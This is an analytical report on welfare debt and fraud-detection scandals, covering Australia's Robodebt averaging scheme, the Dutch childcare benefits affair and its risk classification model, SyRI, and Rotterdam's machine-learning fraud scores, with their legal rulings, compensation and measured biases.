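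Claimants could challenge decisions at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and Murphy counts about 29 decisions up to May 2017 in which its members rejected averaging as a basis for debt. Human Services carried out the tribunal's instructions in each case, did not appeal, and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, says in an interview with the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts. With so few people appealing, the tribunal could correct individual errors but had no effect on the scheme.

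In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft opinion that officials could not use averages of tax office figures to determine entitlement. The Department of Social Services never asked for a final version.

### Amato and the end of averaging

Two claimants took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, brought by a claimant named Masterton, government lawyers told Human Services in March that it had no statutory basis for treating an average as her income. The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, but it also asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September the Solicitor-General similarly concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared.

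The second case was Amato's. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averages, and eight days later it consented to court declarations that her debt was invalid. Its own lawyers had suspected at the beginning, more than four years earlier, that such debts were invalid.

*Accountability and justice* gives an estimate, made before the inquiry, of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts. Murphy's figure is at least $1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each on average. The government had collected about $751 million of this from 381,000 people. In 2020 it promised to refund that money and cancelled the remaining debts.

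Some of these people had been overpaid, and the department could sometimes establish a real debt after checking payslips, so not every Robodebt was a false positive. The Royal Commission could not tell how many recovered debts would have proved too small to cover the cost of collecting them. In each case, however, the government demanded money without evidence of a debt and without having tried to get any.

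### What the notices did to people

If people still on benefits did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days of the notice, the department deducted money from their payments. For others, it could order the seizure of tax refunds or money in bank accounts, and it issued most of these orders automatically. Some people first heard of their debt from a private debt collector.

When Murphy considered the first class-action settlement in 2021, 680 people had filed objections. Many described financial hardship, anxiety and the shame of being treated as welfare cheats. Some had contemplated suicide. One mother told the court her son had died by suicide after the government demanded money she said he did not owe.

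The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and the timing of a debt notice does not by itself prove that the notice contributed. But Beach (2026), the judge who approved the second settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, referred to many documented cases in which a death was connected to a Robodebt. Officials may have reviewed such cases one at a time, but the deaths did not lead either department to review how it raised debts.

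### Two attitudes to welfare

The Royal Commission contrasts two attitudes to welfare. One is to give support willingly, because many citizens will need it at some point in their lives, whether they are studying, looking for work, old, disabled or disadvantaged. The other is to regard recipients as "a drag on the national economy" and try to reduce their cost by any means available, including making claims onerous, keeping staff out of reach, and clawing money back whether or not the debt is just. Holmes regards Robodebt as an example of the second attitude.

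She had evidence for this beyond the arithmetic. In January 2015, Morrison had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The government often mentioned the income-matching scheme together with a police-backed campaign against welfare fraud, although the evidence before the Commission was that fraud was minuscule. Nobody consulted welfare organisations about how the scheme would affect claimants. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community groups, wrote to the minister to explain why averaging gave wrong answers. In response, the government defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media.

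It is less clear whether the scheme measured people's worth by their productivity. No rule or score ranked claimants by earnings, and the scheme was hardest on people who had recently held jobs. An agency that valued claimants for their output would have had little reason to start with them. In the worked example, the department uses the woman's productive months to deny that she was in need later.

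The stronger charge is that the agency left claimants' losses out when it judged the scheme. In the British travel-data exercise, HMRC may simply have failed to measure what families lost. Australian officials had the pilot results, warnings from staff, the Council's letter and the tribunal decisions, yet they continued to judge the scheme by reviews and savings. Claimants' losses did not affect any decision until a court case threatened to force a change.

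The Commission also found that current and former claimants had less protection than other debtors, because in 2016 Parliament removed the six-year limit on court action to recover social security debts. Holmes saw no reason for the difference and recommended restoring the limit. The charge that welfare systems treat productivity as a measure of worth requires this kind of unequal care, but the loss of protection did not closely track earnings. A former student who now earned a good salary lost the same protection as someone still on Newstart.

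### Officials and compensation

In 2021 Murphy found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission later obtained thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen, and it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter.

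That body published its findings in March 2026. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers as they prepared the 2015 Cabinet submission. It made the same finding against Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that he had received misleading advice.

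The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It makes findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions from its investigation. In a statement that day, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2026) said the findings would be devastating for victims and their families. The investigation covered only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, so clearing someone of corruption did not mean the NACC approved of how they had run the scheme.

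The documents also reopened the class action. The first settlement, for $112 million, mostly compensated people for the time the government had held their money. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients got less than $300. Two members of the class sought to appeal, arguing that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. The government agreed to a new settlement before any court had tried that claim, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026.

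Under its terms the government will pay up to $548.5 million on top of the original $112 million. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, up to $60 million for administration and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. People from whom the government wrongly recovered money can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who paid nothing, or whose recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount recovered, can get $1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. For the first time, people close to someone who died can also claim, if the debt materially contributed to the death and they became ill as a result.

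SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The withdrawn debts and the two settlements add up to about the same amount, $2.42 billion. If SBS reached its figure this way, its cost figure includes money that the state had no right to claim. Without the refunds and cancelled debts, the cost is about $1.6 billion, made up of $660.5 million for the two settlements and the $971 million that Money magazine reports government agencies spent on the scheme. That is almost as much as the whole 2015 package was supposed to save.

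About 125,000 people have registered for the new settlement, fewer than a third of the number against whom the government raised unlawful debts. In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill to stop the compensation from counting as income and reducing people's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that helped fund the appeal has gone to court over its own payout, for which Beach allowed $35 million. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that claimants would have their money before the end of 2026, but estimates given to Beach put the last fixed payments by February 2027 and the last individual ones by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

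## How Dutch childcare fraud control had to pay for itself

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal overlapped with Robodebt and lasted longer. The tax authority, which also pays benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and took back their childcare allowance, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill. Unlike the many Robodebt claimants who were billed for overpayments that never happened, Dutch parents had usually received the money and spent it on childcare, and then had to return all of it.

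### Paid first, checked later

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report on the algorithm behind some of the checks, describes the terms of the childcare allowance, which began in 2005. Parents living legally in the Netherlands could claim it if they worked or studied and used a registered day-care centre. The government covered up to 96% of the cost for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income ones, and parents paid the rest, known as the personal contribution. The tax authority paid the allowance in advance and settled the final amount later. The work condition is little evidence of whose interests counted, since the allowance exists to cover care while parents work or study.

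The authority had little room to be lenient at that later stage. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the House of Representatives' inquiry into the scandal, describes how this came about. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on new laws and is the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it thought the benefits department had to run like a machine and exceptions would disrupt it. Parliament considered adding the clause but did not pursue it. Until 2011 the department also had such poor software that it sometimes checked a claim five years after paying it, so parents could repeat a mistake for years before they were told.

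### One mistake, a whole year's allowance

When the department found an error, such as an unsigned contract or a contribution that a parent had not fully paid, it reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose two families each use childcare costing €10,000 a year and leave €100 of the bill unpaid. The last row of the table shows what they would owe if the department instead recalculated the allowance on the €9,900 each family paid.

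| | Family on the 96% rate | Family on the 33.3% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance received | €9,600 | €3,330 |
| Personal contribution due | €400 | €6,670 |
| Repayment under "all or nothing" | €9,600 | €3,330 |
| Repayment in proportion to the error | €96 | €33.30 |

Because its allowance was larger, the poorer family owes almost three times as much for the same mistake, and it has less money to repay the debt.

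The law did not explicitly require the department to cut the allowance to zero when a parent had paid no contribution. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could do so. He thought the position could be argued, but he saw room for a partial allowance and advised judging each case on its merits. The department chose the strict reading and defended it in court, and the Council of State let it stand. The department then applied the same rule to administrative errors.

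The rulings made the policy of full recovery hard to reverse. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted one group of parents to pay only their missing contributions. After a Council of State ruling that December, his officials told him that full recovery was the only legal option, and he accepted this. Two years later the tax authority proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, but officials at the social affairs ministry, which ran childcare policy, did not want a change. The Council of State abandoned its position in October 2019, and the government switched to proportionate repayments that December.

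Hans Blokpoel, a former managing director of the tax authority, told the committee that the rule was "incredibly far removed from what we are used to on the tax front". He said that when a taxpayer made a mistake, staff first asked whether it was deliberate, and usually corrected it. This comparison gives the charge about productivity some support, because the same organisation took less care over people who claimed money from the state than over people who paid it. The difference in treatment depended on the type of payment and not the parent's earnings, since a well-paid couple on the 33.3% rate faced the same rule. But the penalty grew as income fell, and ministers left it in place for years after officials had warned them of the large sums involved.

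### The €25 million a year

In spring 2013 the Dutch media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare allowances. The case did not involve childcare, but it led to tougher checks on all benefits. By the end of that summer the finance ministry had written a business case that gave the benefits department €25 million a year for extra monitoring, €16.5 million of it from the social affairs ministry's childcare budget. The department had to earn the €25 million back every year by reducing the benefits it awarded incorrectly. Its directors ran the department on this basis until 2019.

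Amnesty describes this as pressure to seize enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them, whether or not the accusations were right. Gerard Blankestijn, who directed the department at the time, told the inquiry that the savings came from regular work, such as turning down people who did not live in the Netherlands, and that "fraud business case" was a poor name for it. But he agreed that the ministries that had put in money wanted it back, and he reported on progress regularly.

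Governments often fund checks this way, and DWP's counter-fraud money also comes with expected savings. The Dutch arrangement was more dangerous because it was combined with the strict repayment rule. If the department counted the whole repayment as a saving, the poorer family in the table would contribute €9,600 towards the target for a €96 error. About 2,600 such families would cover the €25 million annual target, compared with about 260,000 under proportionate repayment. A manager with that target had a reason to leave the strict rule alone, even if she never wanted to accuse an innocent parent.

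The target's best-documented effect was to delay parents' objections, some of which may have been valid. In late 2018 the department moved staff from handling objections to monitoring so that it could meet the business case. Agaath Cleyndert, Blankestijn's successor, had to postpone 1,950 objections by six weeks on her second day in the job. It is much harder to establish whether any caseworker rejected a valid claim to help meet the target. An official advisory committee on benefits, which reported before the inquiry, thought the incentive had produced a form of moral corruption. Weekers told the inquiry that the business case was fine unless people treated it as a target, which would make it a perverse incentive.

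### The risk classification model

The extra money also paid for new monitoring teams, who checked the claims that a statistical model picked out. The department ran this "risk classification model" every month from April 2013 to November 2019, before paying out rent and childcare allowances. The junior finance minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, explains how the model worked in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

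1. Analysts and enforcement staff chose indicators from past experience. There were several dozen.
2. Staff supplied examples of correct and incorrect applications, and regularly added new ones.
3. The software worked out which combinations of indicators, and which cut-off values, best separated the two groups. It repeated this as the examples changed, so an indicator's weight could differ from month to month.
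4. It gave each application or change a score, and staff checked the highest scorers by hand, as many as they had time for.

The software combined indicators. Two people registered at an address might be a single parent and a child, or two adults with no child there, which would be odd for a childcare claim, so the software linked the number of residents to the number of children. It looked only for correlations, and nobody first established whether an indicator helped cause errors.

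One indicator was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the department had used it from at least March 2016 to October 2018. In 2020 the regulator ruled that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority.

Developers first trained the model on cases from the forerunner of a register of fraud signals. Later examples included decisions about people on a watch list, for whom staff reviewed every application or change. Those reviewers applied the all-or-nothing rule, so a claim with a small unpaid contribution could enter the training data as an incorrect application, just like a claim for a child who never went to day care. The model was therefore learning to predict what strict officials would reject, which is a poor proxy for fraud.

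A high score alone did not stop an allowance. Staff skipped applications where nothing had changed or that they had checked recently. For the rest, they requested evidence of working hours, contributions and a registered centre, sometimes covering a long period. Amnesty says that selection immediately suspended payments. But Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits department under its present name, reports that new applicants waited for their money until the check was over, while existing claimants who had requested a change kept receiving the old amount.

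According to Amnesty, the officials doing these checks could not see what information had produced a score. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Even experts would have struggled to explain an individual score, because removing one indicator made the others shift to compensate. When MPs asked for the model in 2021, the Ministry of Finance replied that it could not easily turn the software into readable documents.

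The department also used a much simpler rule, called "high allowance, high risk", which flagged childcare claims above a certain yearly amount for checks. Low-income families receive a larger allowance for the same childcare bill, so they were more likely to exceed the threshold. The rule involved no machine learning and selected parents because they cost the state more.

### Whom the checks and labels fell on

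In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published an analysis of childcare allowance applications from 2014 and 2018. According to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face some kind of supervision. In 2014 the model was eight times as likely to select them for further checks. The institute concluded that there was enough reason to suspect discrimination that the burden of proof shifted to the tax authority, which would have to show in each case that it had not discriminated.

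Removing the citizenship question would not have been enough to prevent discrimination. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) gave parliament an analysis of the people the model selected between 2014 and 2019. According to Dienst Toeslagen's summary of it, another indicator, based on age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

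The institute found a similar gap in who was labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence", the most damaging step for many families. Parents of foreign descent were seven times as likely to receive the label in 2014 and five times as likely in 2018. Normally, a parent who owed money could ask for a personal repayment plan based on what she could afford. After two years the authority stopped asking for payments, though it could still deduct the rest from benefits and tax refunds for three more years. A parent with the label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which is €400 a month for the poorer family in the example. If she missed payments, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and she could lose access to debt counselling.

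Amnesty reports that the authority applied the label by default, without checking, to parents it already considered fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. The evidence for the €3,000 rule is a February 2016 memo that proposed it as a quick way to clear 7,000 requests for personal plans. The inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal. But Van Huffelen later admitted in a letter that staff had often given the label without good grounds, or too quickly when the debt was above a certain amount.

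Cut-offs like these disadvantage poorer families, as the repayments do. Under the all-or-nothing approach, a family on the 96% rate owes €3,000 once its yearly childcare bill reaches €3,125, while a family on the 33.3% rate owes that much only when its bill reaches about €9,000. The size of a debt in this system was not evidence of intent and mostly reflected how much help a family had needed.

Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. When the government checked a random sample in 2020, it found that by current standards 94% of the labels were unjustified, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parent what it was. A common reason for the label was that a parent had reported late that her childcare had stopped.

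### Two inquiries and a growing bill

The 2020 committee concluded that the cabinet, parliament and courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and the government fell in January 2021. Risk profiles were outside the committee's remit. A second inquiry, published by the House of Representatives as *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), examined the model as well as the causes of the scandal. Its members criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and said the department had spread unlawfully processed data and risk scores. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) adds that they blamed MPs and journalists for pushing each other towards tougher policy. It also reports that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their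 homes. The second committee warned that a similar scandal could happen again at any time.

The government has promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) counted 43,753 victims by the end of 2025, out of nearly 70,000 parents who had received a full assessment or were due one. The average payment after that assessment was about €40,400. The whole recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, out of a total budget of €11.3 billion. The business case that was supposed to make the checks pay for themselves would need more than 450 years to bring in €11.3 billion. By October 2026, the budget was close to €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

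The number of victims is now in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the parents compensated had not been victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), officials had recognised them as victims on the assumption that the tax authority stopped their allowance without writing to them first. Records showed that it had sent many of them letters, and government auditors had found no reason to doubt those records. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the junior minister responsible for compensation, calls the report incorrect and incomplete. She argues that the records show only that a standard letter went out, and that a parent could be a victim on several grounds at once, such as losing an allowance over a trivial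 irregularity. Her objection to the figure of 20,000 is fair, but it does not show that the official total is right. Palmen has ruled out reassessing everyone because it would cause unrest and delay, so the true number will probably remain unknown.

Many recognised victims are still waiting for compensation beyond the basic payment. More than 20,000 parents had claimed for additional losses by June 2026. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling many of these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 deadline. The state may also have to pay more. According to parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), a court in The Hague has held the state liable for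 harm to the children of one affected parent, in a ruling made public on 25 November.

### Was the tool or the policy to blame?

The journalist Jesse Frederik argued in a 2020 article, whose title translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators", that the harm came from the law, the courts that upheld the strict reading of it, and the recovery rules. Critics of the model reply that software selected the families affected by those rules, in large numbers and without their knowledge. Amnesty, the best-known of these critics, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

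The figures mostly support Frederik's side. Dienst Toeslagen counted almost 93,000 applications that the model had selected, about 26,000 of them for childcare and the rest for rent. They came from more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were recognised victims of the scandal. That is about one in eight of the 43,753 victims recognised by the end of 2025. The share is approximate because the department published the 5,500 figure in January 2024, and the government has recognised more victims since.

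The best-known cases came from a special anti-fraud team, not from the model. The team investigated childcare organisations, and the department then stopped the allowances of whole groups of their customers, sometimes when investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the organisation. Managers called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed that 80% of the parents were in the wrong. They had no data to support the figure, and they knew that innocent parents would suffer. Van Huffelen told parliament that the team had not used the model for these cases, only database searches to list the families involved.

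Dienst Toeslagen also compared how staff treated 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 selected by other checks, and found no sign that they treated the model's cases more harshly. Among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for evidence, staff sent a reminder to 71 of 221 in the model's group and 14 of 197 in the other. The department was studying its own conduct, though two outside professors checked the method and results. A larger weakness is that officials also considered the people in the comparison groups high risk. The result shows that the model's cases fared no worse than others in a harsh system, but the study did not test whether the model had been right to select them.

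In 60% to 70% of the selected applications, staff reduced or stopped the allowance. This high rate isn't good evidence that the model worked, because a missing signature could count as a success, and so could an official's misjudgement if the parent did not get it overturned. Only about 3,700 objections followed. Most parents may have accepted the decision, or they may have seen little point in fighting an office that was slow to answer and a court that had already sided with it.

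The all-or-nothing policy explains most of the financial ruin. If the department had kept that policy but never built the model, the parents in the group investigations and those selected for their high allowances would have lost just as much. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the amount overpaid because of a mistake, the family in the table would have waited for a check and repaid €96, and few families would have lost their homes over a debt that size.

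That second version would still have been discriminatory. Parents without Dutch citizenship would have waited for money and searched for old payslips more often than Dutch citizens, because of a score that neither they nor the caseworker could examine. Court rulings do not excuse this, because no judge had told the department to score people by nationality. Because the model learned from decisions made under the strict rule, a softer recovery policy would have reduced some of the harm without correcting the patterns the model used to flag people.

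## Fraud-risk scores in SyRI, Rotterdam and systems still in use

The childcare model was one of many tools Dutch agencies have used to decide whom to investigate. Some of the others also learned from past cases, while officials built the rest by hand, assigning points to facts that seemed linked to cheating. Both kinds of score can only use what the agency has on file, and welfare offices collect a lot of information about hardship, such as debts, moves and broken relationships.

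### The records SyRI linked

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie (system risk indication), let Dutch public bodies pool their files to look for fraud in benefits, tax and employment. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended SyRI, municipalities, the tax authority, the benefits agencies, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could ask the social affairs minister to run a project. The rules listed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not qualify. The categories included wages, tax, property, housing, debts, pensions, fines, permits and health insurance, as well as whether someone had to take a civic integration course and whether they were meeting their duties to get back into work.

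A project ran in four steps:

1. A foundation that handles data for municipalities replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, then linked the files.
2. Software gave points for each risk indicator it found. The rarer the indicator, the more points it earned.
3. The foundation decoded the records of everyone above a cut-off and sent them to the labour inspectorate.
4. Analysts there chose who was worth investigating, and the minister sent "risk reports" on those people to the bodies that had asked for the project.

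The reports stayed in a register for two years. Nobody told the people concerned, who could find out that they were in the register only by asking.

Some of the indicators the government described in court were sensible, such as a person receiving social assistance as a single householder and a healthcare allowance as half of a married couple. The two records cannot both be right, so an official has good reason to ask about them. Another indicator was a person renting several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time, which is odd but involves no conflict between records. The government did not disclose which indicators it had used in any project, or how many points each was worth.

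### What SyRI found

An earlier version of the file-linking technique had been in use since 2008. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2015), a letter from the minister to parliament, covers 21 completed projects, 19 of which searched particular neighbourhoods. The projects produced about €22 million, of which €12.3 million was tax bills and fines and only €4.8 million came from reclaimed or stopped benefits and benefit fines. In one Almelo neighbourhood the teams recovered nothing. The letter does not give the projects' costs or compare their results with those of the 138 projects that inspection teams had run without the technique, so it is weak evidence that linking files worked better than ordinary inspection.

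SyRI did worse after it gained its own legal basis in 2014. Officials used it in Rotterdam, Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel and ran into practical or technical problems, according to Computable's *Anti-fraudesysteem Syri schendt privacy* (2020). In Capelle it produced 137 risk reports covering 41 addresses. None of these reports played a part in an investigation, according to Buitenweg and Van Ark's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2019), an exchange between an MP and the junior social affairs minister. Van Ark blamed incorrectly completed data fields. A draft of the project's own report, which came up in their 2020 exchange under the same title, gave a different reason. It said most of the risk reports repeated things officials already knew or contained outdated information.

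In the 2019 exchange the MP also asked how many deliberate offences the project had uncovered. Van Ark replied that intent makes no difference in enforcing social security law and that officials do not record it separately. SyRI was supposed to improve by learning from the results of its reports, but those results did not separate deliberate fraud from mistakes such as misreading a form.

### Why the court stopped it

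Several civil rights groups and two authors sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI law breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The judges accepted most of the government's case. They agreed that fraud undermines public support for social security, and that the state should use new technology against it. They noted figures the claimants had not contested, including about €153 million a year in social security fraud, and saw a pressing need to act. They also rejected the argument that the government had to show in advance that SyRI was effective.

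The court ruled against the SyRI law because nobody outside the government could check the tool. The government called the model a simple decision tree but did not show how it had built or validated it, so people could not defend themselves against a risk report. The government confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the model would link suspicion to low social status or an immigrant background, and could not tell whether anyone had removed that risk. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It also objected that no independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed all the data it requested.

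The government did not appeal. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), Van Ark said this was partly because the tool had not proved efficient or effective, and that she wanted to develop a new one. She correctly noted that the court had treated data analysis and algorithms as legitimate. The ruling applied to one law, and other agencies went on scoring claimants.

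### Inside Rotterdam's model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank about 30,000 people on welfare. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to obtain such a system, and of the dozens of cities it approached, only Rotterdam handed over its model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of it instead, but the code behind the charts contained the data, without names or addresses.

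Rotterdam's model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, neighbourhood, relationships, language skills and caseworkers' subjective comments, some of them about the person's appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, with each new tree built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. In each tree, the answers to up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, determined a number. Software combined the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Officials referred the highest-scoring tenth for investigation and investigated about 1,000 people a year on average.

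Some investigations only involved checking bank statements. In others, inspectors visited homes and reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says that thousands of people have been investigated because of high scores since 2018, and that hundreds lost their benefits.

Developers had trained the model on people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes" label covered any breach of the rules, deliberate or not, which largely explains why signs of need came to count as grounds for suspicion. Recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation. A young mother who has left her partner, moved twice and borrowed money from her sister therefore has more chances to make a mistake, however honest she is, than a man who has lived alone on the same benefit for ten years.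 A model trained on these labels will tend to pick people with complicated lives.

### How the scores changed

Lighthouse Reports tested the model by comparing the scores of real groups in the data, such as parents and non-parents. It also copied the whole dataset, changed one fact for everybody, for instance making them all women and then all men, and compared the scores. This second test isolates the effect of that fact because everything else stays the same. "Flagged" in the table means scoring above the cutoff for the top tenth of the training data.

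| Comparison | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | Same people, language changed | 2.2 times as likely to be flagged |
| Women and men | Same people, sex changed | 1.25 times as likely |
| People with and without money problems | Real groups | More than twice as likely |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | Same people, several facts changed | Almost three times as likely |
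| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | Same people, several facts changed | More than five times as likely |

Age affected the scores most. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, with younger people scoring higher. When the testers gave everyone in the data the profile of a 28-year-old mother with money problems, more than 28% crossed the threshold.

Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the flagged group as in the data as a whole. When the testers gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure fell to 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that parents have in common, such as past relationships.

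Higher scores for young people or mothers would be accurate if those groups broke the rules more often, but the testers could not check this because the city withheld the labels. The model's overall accuracy is better documented, and it was poor. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. In the city's random checks, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, so if that evaluation held in practice, roughly 315 of every 1,000 people the model picked would have broken one and 685 would not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed one of the city's performance charts, called the model "essentially random guessing".

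Rotterdam had written code to test whether the model flagged too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status, but confirmed that it never used the code. It changed the model's inputs four times, then suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. It has since acknowledged that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

### Learning from past suspicion

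Rotterdam's training data was not a fair sample of its claimants. The city had picked some people at random and others because of an anonymous tip or because officials had decided to investigate a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the data had a "yes" label, compared with 21% of those checked at random. Age was the model's most important input, but only 52 people in the data were under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880.

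Suppose 20% of women and 20% of men break a rule. The city checks 100 women because of tips, which are often accurate, and finds 50 breaches. It checks 100 men because of where they live and finds 20. A model trained on these 200 people will rate women as two and a half times as risky as men, even though both groups break the rule equally often. The next year officials use the model to choose whom to check, so they check mostly women. These checks find some breaches, and the results go back into the training data. Officials learn little about the men they no longer check, so nothing in the data corrects the mistake.

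Random checks are the obvious remedy for the skew, because they show how common errors are among people nobody suspects. Rotterdam did some, as DWP does for its advances model. But Rotterdam mixed the random cases with the rest, and retraining the model on the mixture every year did not remove the skew.

### Does a high score mean low productivity?

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam's model continued something older. On their account, Dutch reforms since the 1970s linked state support to a person's capacity for economic productivity, and public debate portrayed migrants and single mothers as people who failed to measure up. The model's categories, such as language courses and partner history, then carried those judgements into its scores. They conclude that someone could have spotted the bias before launch by examining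 the categories.

That conclusion is convincing for language. Rotterdam's own audit office named fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to discrimination. The link to productivity is weaker. Everyone the model ranked was on welfare, so it was not comparing earners with non-earners. One of its inputs, the caseworker's estimate of how long a person would need to find a job, is close to a measure of productivity. People who had not passed the Dutch test were often expected to take longer, so the effects of the two inputs are hard to separate. Changing only the estimate would show whether worse job prospects raised a person's risk score.

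The clearer finding is that, of two people in Rotterdam with equally correct claims, the poorer one was more likely to get a home visit. This is close to treating productivity as worth, since the city took less care to avoid harming someone who had less. The city could reply that it was predicting errors and not ranking people, which is true of its intentions.

### The scorecard and the student grants

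The Dutch fraud scorecard rated welfare applicants without machine learning. It was a spreadsheet with a short program attached, which officials filled in when someone applied. The Dutch employee insurance agency, UWV, made it available nationwide more than twenty years ago, and the trade union federation FNV counts 158 municipalities that used it from 2004. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that it added risk points for factors such as driving a taxi, having a certain level of education or living in a "risk neighbourhood", a label based on somebody's opinion. No outside body ever validated the points. One woman filled in a reconstruction of the scorecard and came out as high risk, partly because of her debts. Her municipality had visited and checked her repeatedly, in line with its rules for high scorers, though nobody could confirm what score it had given her.

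Officials withdrew the scorecard in 2020 because, after the childcare scandal, they worried about how it looked. Some municipalities kept using a different product that contained the same calculation, and four of them agreed to stop when reporters asked about it.

The student finance agency, DUO, had a similar problem. Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, so some pretend to have moved out. From about 2011 to 2023, DUO used a risk score to choose which students to investigate. Van Schie and colleagues cite a group of lawyers who reported that 97% of the 397 accused students they represented had a migration background. These students were not a random sample of those accused, but the government accepted that DUO had discriminated. It apologised, repaid the fines and paid compensation.

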